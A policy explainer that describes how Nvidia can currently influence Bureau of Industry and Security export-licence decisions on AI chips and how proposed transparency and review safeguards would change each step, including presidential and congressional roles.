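At present, Nvidia's lawyer can phone the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before filing and say that no buyer will accept a particular licence condition. BIS publishes no record of the call. If it drops the condition, reviewers receive an application that meets the weaker terms. They may still object, because BIS regulations require them to consider each party's reliability and any available intelligence. If the Defense Department objects, a Commerce official can overrule it, subject to appeal. BIS must give Nvidia its reasons for refusing a licence, but when it approves one, the public normally learns nothing. A congressional committee finds out only if it asks or if a yearly report covers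 the buyer.

With the safeguards, the same application would go differently:

| Step | What would change | Nvidia's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | BIS checks the chip against limits in the statute and refuses anything above them | Blocked for banned chips |
| The phone call | Nvidia files a summary of its request within two days | Visible |
| The claim that no buyer will agree | BIS asks several buyers directly, and a laboratory tests whether they could supply the names | Blocked if the claim is false |
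| Review | A cleared advocate argues for keeping the condition, and officials can't join Nvidia for two years | Weakened |
| Before approval | Two committees get 30 days' notice, including any objection from Defense | Visible to Congress |
| A year later | BIS publishes the buyer, quantity, conditions and deliveries | Visible to everyone |

If the buyers really would refuse, BIS could still drop the condition, and Nvidia would have a public record supporting its case. The notice period would extend the ordinary 90-day limit to about 120 days if the laboratory and the advocate did their work during the review. Nvidia says the H200 licences took more than half a year anyway.

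Huang could still take the request straight to the president. A log would record that meeting only if it covered the White House. The president could then tell BIS to approve the sale, regardless of what the laboratory or the advocate had found. Congress would have 30 days to object, but it would probably need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop him. He could not, however, approve the sale of a chip that the statute banned.
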